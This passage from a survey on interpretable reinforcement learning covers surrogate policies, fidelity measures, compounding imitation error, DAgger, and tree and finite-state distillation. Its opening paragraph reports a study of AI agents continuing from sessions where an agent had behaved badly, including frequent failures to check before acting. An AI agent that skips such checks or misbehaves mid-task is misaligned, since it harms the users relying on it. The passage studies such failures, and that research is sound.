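We can examine a model more directly by putting several models in the same situation. Min and colleagues cut recorded sessions just before a turn in which an agent had behaved badly. They gave the record up to that point to nine models and graded each model's next turn. The models responded acceptably in 22.9% to 33.5% of cases. The kind of situation made a much larger difference than the choice of model. On average, the models passed 67.9% of the time when they had to write a valid tool call, but 8.1% of the time when they should have checked something before going on.

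Min and colleagues chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so these rates don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. They also graded only one turn, so a model that skipped a check might have detected its mistake a few steps later.

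## How much accuracy a simpler model costs

Replay fitness is an easy test because Cho and colleagues' machines only had to allow the agent's next activity. A surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate a policy, has to choose the next action itself, so we can compare its choices and results with the original policy's.

### Four measures that can disagree

Milani and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is how faithfully an explanation reproduces a model's predictions, from performance, which is the usual score for the task. For a policy that acts over many steps, we can measure at least four things:

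- the share of single actions on which the surrogate and the policy agree, usually in states that the policy visited
- the share of whole runs in which they take the same actions from start to finish
- the difference between their average returns
- how often a person who has studied the surrogate correctly predicts what the policy will do.

Take the corridor agent that remembers the cue, and two surrogates for it. One always turns left. The other follows the cue, but waits for one step when it first reaches cell 5. Suppose a reader understands each surrogate perfectly and uses it to predict the agent's turn:

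| Surrogate | Actions that match | Whole runs that match | Return lost | Turns predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 99% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Waits once, then follows the cue | 98% | 0% | 0.01 | 100% |

The surrogate that always turns left matches more actions and more whole runs, but its return drops sharply and it predicts the turn no better than chance. The other surrogate never matches a whole run, but it is much better for nearly every purpose.

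Agents with equal returns can also behave differently. An agent that always turns left and one that always turns right both average −0.51. In Pong, Danesh and colleagues' pruned machine and the original both won 21–0, but the pruned machine repeated one loop of actions while the original used three.

Asking people to predict the agent's actions is the most direct test of an explanation. Someone who applies a surrogate without mistakes will predict correctly exactly as often as the surrogate agrees with the policy. But people make mistakes, especially with a large surrogate, so measuring their accuracy takes a user study.

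### Why long runs cost more

If errors are independent, a simpler model that agrees with the policy on 99% of actions has only a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of matching it for 500 steps in a row. With 99.9% agreement, the chance is 61%.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A surrogate with 99% agreement could make all its errors in one run out of 100 and match the other 99 completely, or make five errors in every 500-step run and match no run completely. Action agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well a surrogate matches long sequences, which we have to measure separately.

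A wrong action also changes what happens next. It may take the surrogate to a state that the original policy never visits, so the training data contain no example of what to do there, and more errors follow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the original policy, π̂ is the surrogate, T is the number of steps, and ε is the surrogate's error rate. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that we measure ε in the states the original policy visits. The T² arises, roughly, because the chance of making any error in T steps is at most Tε, and after the first error the surrogate may incur the maximum cost for up to T steps.

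For a run of 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 250, half the largest possible total. At an error rate of 1% it allows 2,500, which is uninformative because the total can't exceed 500.

This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model learns from correct sequences to predict each item from the one before, but then has to rely on its own output. Their formula fits a task where one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With a 1% error rate, the model makes about 225 mistakes in 500 steps, compared with five if it always received the correct previous item.

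A finite-state machine can fail in the same way. If the corridor machine wrongly moves from Remember-left to Remember-right in cell 10, it stays in Remember-right until it turns the wrong way.

### Training on the surrogate's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to reduce this problem:

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and train a surrogate on them.
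2. Run the surrogate and record the states that it reaches.
3. Compute the action that the original policy would take in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the data, train a new surrogate on all of it, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the surrogate that does best in a final test.

If ε now stands for the error rate in the surrogate's own states, the bound becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the original policy takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the error rate is still 0.1% and the original policy can recover from any mistake at a cost of 3. The extra cost over 500 steps is then at most 1.5 instead of 250. But if a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

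DAgger suits surrogates well because the original policy is a program, which can label as many states as we like. To label states from a surrogate's run, a recurrent policy must be given the run's whole history, because its action depends on its hidden state. More data won't help if the surrogate is too simple for the task; for example, a surrogate without memory can't learn to follow the cue, however much data it is trained on.

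That limitation also affects newer, more optimistic results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the reward lost through imitation need not grow with the square of the run's length, even without DAgger. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave the correct action. If the range of the total reward stays fixed and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the number of recorded runs needed does not have to grow with their length. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse on longer runs.

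However, Foster and colleagues' main results assume that the model can reproduce the original policy exactly, which a much simpler surrogate usually can't. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models that can't, and finds that in the worst case efficient methods are unlikely to substantially avoid an error factor proportional to the run's length. It leaves open whether consulting the original policy during training would help.

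Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances quickly die out. The proof covers imitators that learn only from recordings, so DAgger may avoid the problem. Decision trees may avoid it too, because their output jumps between values instead of changing smoothly.

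### Errors in rare states

Training usually minimises average error, so a small surrogate uses most of its capacity on common situations. A wrong action in a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps lowers action agreement by only 0.01 percentage points. But Koul and colleagues' converted Breakout policy lost much of its score because it failed to press the fire button in one such rare state.

Ringer and Tokic (2026) had the same difficulty with trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They removed the branches that a policy used least, but some of these turned out to be crucial for the reward. Their program therefore measures the return after each batch of cuts and rejects cuts that lower it too much.

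Another remedy is to give more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. One algorithm that does this is Q-DAgger, which Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. It weights each state by

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In the corridor, this equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses. The junction has a weight of 2 and each of the other 50 cells has a weight of 0.01, so the junction has 80% of the total weight. With these weights, the surrogate that always turns left has 60% agreement with the agent instead of 99%.

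The weights are only as good as the Q-values, and they can't help with a state that is missing from the data.

### Replacing a policy or explaining it

How to judge a surrogate depends on what it is for. If it replaces the policy, as Lexpop's controllers do, its own return matters, and it doesn't have to act like the original. A slightly lower return may be acceptable if the new policy is easier to check. Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed to verify properties of small neural networks fell exponentially as the networks became simpler.

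If the surrogate explains a policy that will stay in use, we should judge it by its fidelity to that policy, and any difference is an error even when the surrogate performs better. Suppose a car's policy brakes too late at junctions and the surrogate brakes in time. The surrogate then hides the fault that a supervisor most needs to know about.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a decision tree with DAgger to imitate the agent, then extracts a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree. Milani and colleagues warn that explanations drawn from such a surrogate describe the approximation rather than the original policy.

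DAgger may also leave a small tree with fewer branches for the states that the original policy visits, because the tree must learn to recover from its own mistakes. Anyone who uses the tree as an explanation should therefore check how well it agrees with the original policy in those states as well.

Training a readable policy from the start avoids the question of fidelity, because the policy people read is the one that acts. Of the 88 works on readable policies that Saulières counted, 54 do this and 34 build surrogates.

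### Is the machine the agent?

Milani and colleagues' objection to finite-state machines is similar: the original agent may act like the machine without working that way internally.

A possible reply, from Koul and colleagues' paper, is that quantised bottleneck insertion puts the discrete memory inside the network, so the resulting machine describes how the network actually works, whereas a machine built separately can only be a proxy for it.

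This is a good reply if we then use the converted network. Its memory can pass only one of a limited number of codes to the next step, and the transition table lists the codes it used. But the converted network may be a different agent from the original. The Breakout policy lost most of its score when it was converted, and further training restored part of the score but also changed the network's weights. The reply is more convincing for Bowling and Freeway, where the converted network kept its full score without further training.

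Minimisation makes the machine less like the network. The converted Pong network used about 380 memory states, while the minimised machine that people read has three. The three-state machine reproduces the recorded behaviour, but it doesn't show how even the converted network organises its memory.

The difference matters when conditions change. The five-state machine fits the corridor agent whether the agent counts its steps or watches for the junction. But in a 60-cell corridor, a counting agent would try to turn ten cells too early, and the machine would not predict that error.

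We could test whether the network uses memory as the machine does by altering the network's hidden state. After a left cue, the five-state machine is in the same state in cells 10 and 40. If we copied the network's hidden state from cell 10 into a run that had reached cell 40, an agent that watches for the junction would still turn correctly, but a counting agent would not turn when it reached the junction. If the network passed many such tests, we would have evidence that it works like the machine, which a matching score can't provide.

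### Recent trees and small programs

In a large-scale study, Kohler and colleagues measured what policies lose when they are simplified. They converted trained networks into about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and tiny neural networks. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. In the Atari games, the policies received object positions instead of pixels.

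The small policies almost always matched the original networks on the control problems, but on average they did worse on the robot tasks and Atari games. Training with DAgger clearly worked better than training only on recordings of the original networks. Some small policies could still solve Pong, which has 20 numbers per state, but none could solve Seaquest, which has 180.

Simpler policies sometimes did just as well or better. In LunarLander, simplifying the policy up to a certain point did not reduce the reward. Only sufficiently simple policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. The kind of policy may also explain the Pong result, since trees tended to do best on the Atari games.

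They measured simplicity by rewriting every policy as plain step-by-step Python code, then recording the code's size and how long it took to choose an action. They used size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy, and time to estimate the effort of following one decision. Trees chose actions faster than neural networks, but a small network could have shorter code than a tree with a similar number of parameters. They did not test either measure on people.

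Ringer and Tokic converted ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that specify an action. These are six of the results:

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The LunarLander tree scored above 200 points, the threshold for solving the task, while the network it imitated did not. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. The tree is therefore a good replacement for the network but a doubtful explanation of it, because the two must behave differently in ways that affect the score.

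"Solved" is a weak standard for judging a simpler model. On HalfCheetah, Kohler and colleagues set the threshold at 3,000 points, and Ringer and Tokic's tree easily exceeds it despite losing 44% of the network's return.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. In LunarLander with continuous actions, the full tree averaged 237 points, a tree with 116 leaves averaged 138, and one with 32 leaves averaged 206. The 32-leaf tree may be better than the 116-leaf one, but the scores varied a lot around each average, and the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by testing their selected policies again on 100 new episodes.

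Both studies evaluate the small policies mainly by reward, and none of those policies has memory. For recurrent policies, the best evidence comes from the finite-state methods.

### Size and score compared

The table below compares the score each simpler model kept. For Lunar Lander, the finite-state machines' scores are relative to the extracted machine before pruning or minimisation. The percentages are only roughly comparable across tasks because each task has its own scale and zero point.

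| Simpler model | Task | Size | Score kept | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koul and colleagues, minimised machine | Pong | 3–4 states | 100% | No randomness |
| Koul and colleagues, minimised machine | Breakout | 8–11 states | 49–55% | No randomness |
| Danesh and colleagues, pruned machine | Lunar Lander | 1,321–1,387 states | 95–96% | Random starts |
| Danesh and colleagues, minimised machine | Lunar Lander | 19–41 states | 72–91% | Random starts |
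| Lexpop, Alergia | Seven planning tasks | 4–20 nodes | Within about 10% | Complete model of the task |
| Lexpop, surrogate network | Seven planning tasks | 3 nodes | Within about 5% | Complete model of the task |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth, groups of states | Flappy Bird | 11 groups | 95% | No memory, few features |
| Ringer and Tokic, decision tree | Swimmer | Up to 1,024 leaves | 100% | No memory |
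| Ringer and Tokic, decision tree | Walker2d | Up to 1,024 leaves | 46% | No memory |

Across tasks, a simpler model's size is a poor guide to how much performance it loses. A three-state machine loses nothing in Pong, while a tree with up to 1,024 leaves loses more than half the return in Walker2d. Pong without randomness is an easy case, though, because the machine can replay a game it has already won. In Lunar Lander, where each landing starts differently, the smaller machines kept less of the score.

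The sizes also measure different things. The smallest Pong machine and Lexpop's controller for Evade both have three memory nodes, but the Pong machine's whole table has 30 entries, while the Evade controller may need about 474,000 rows.
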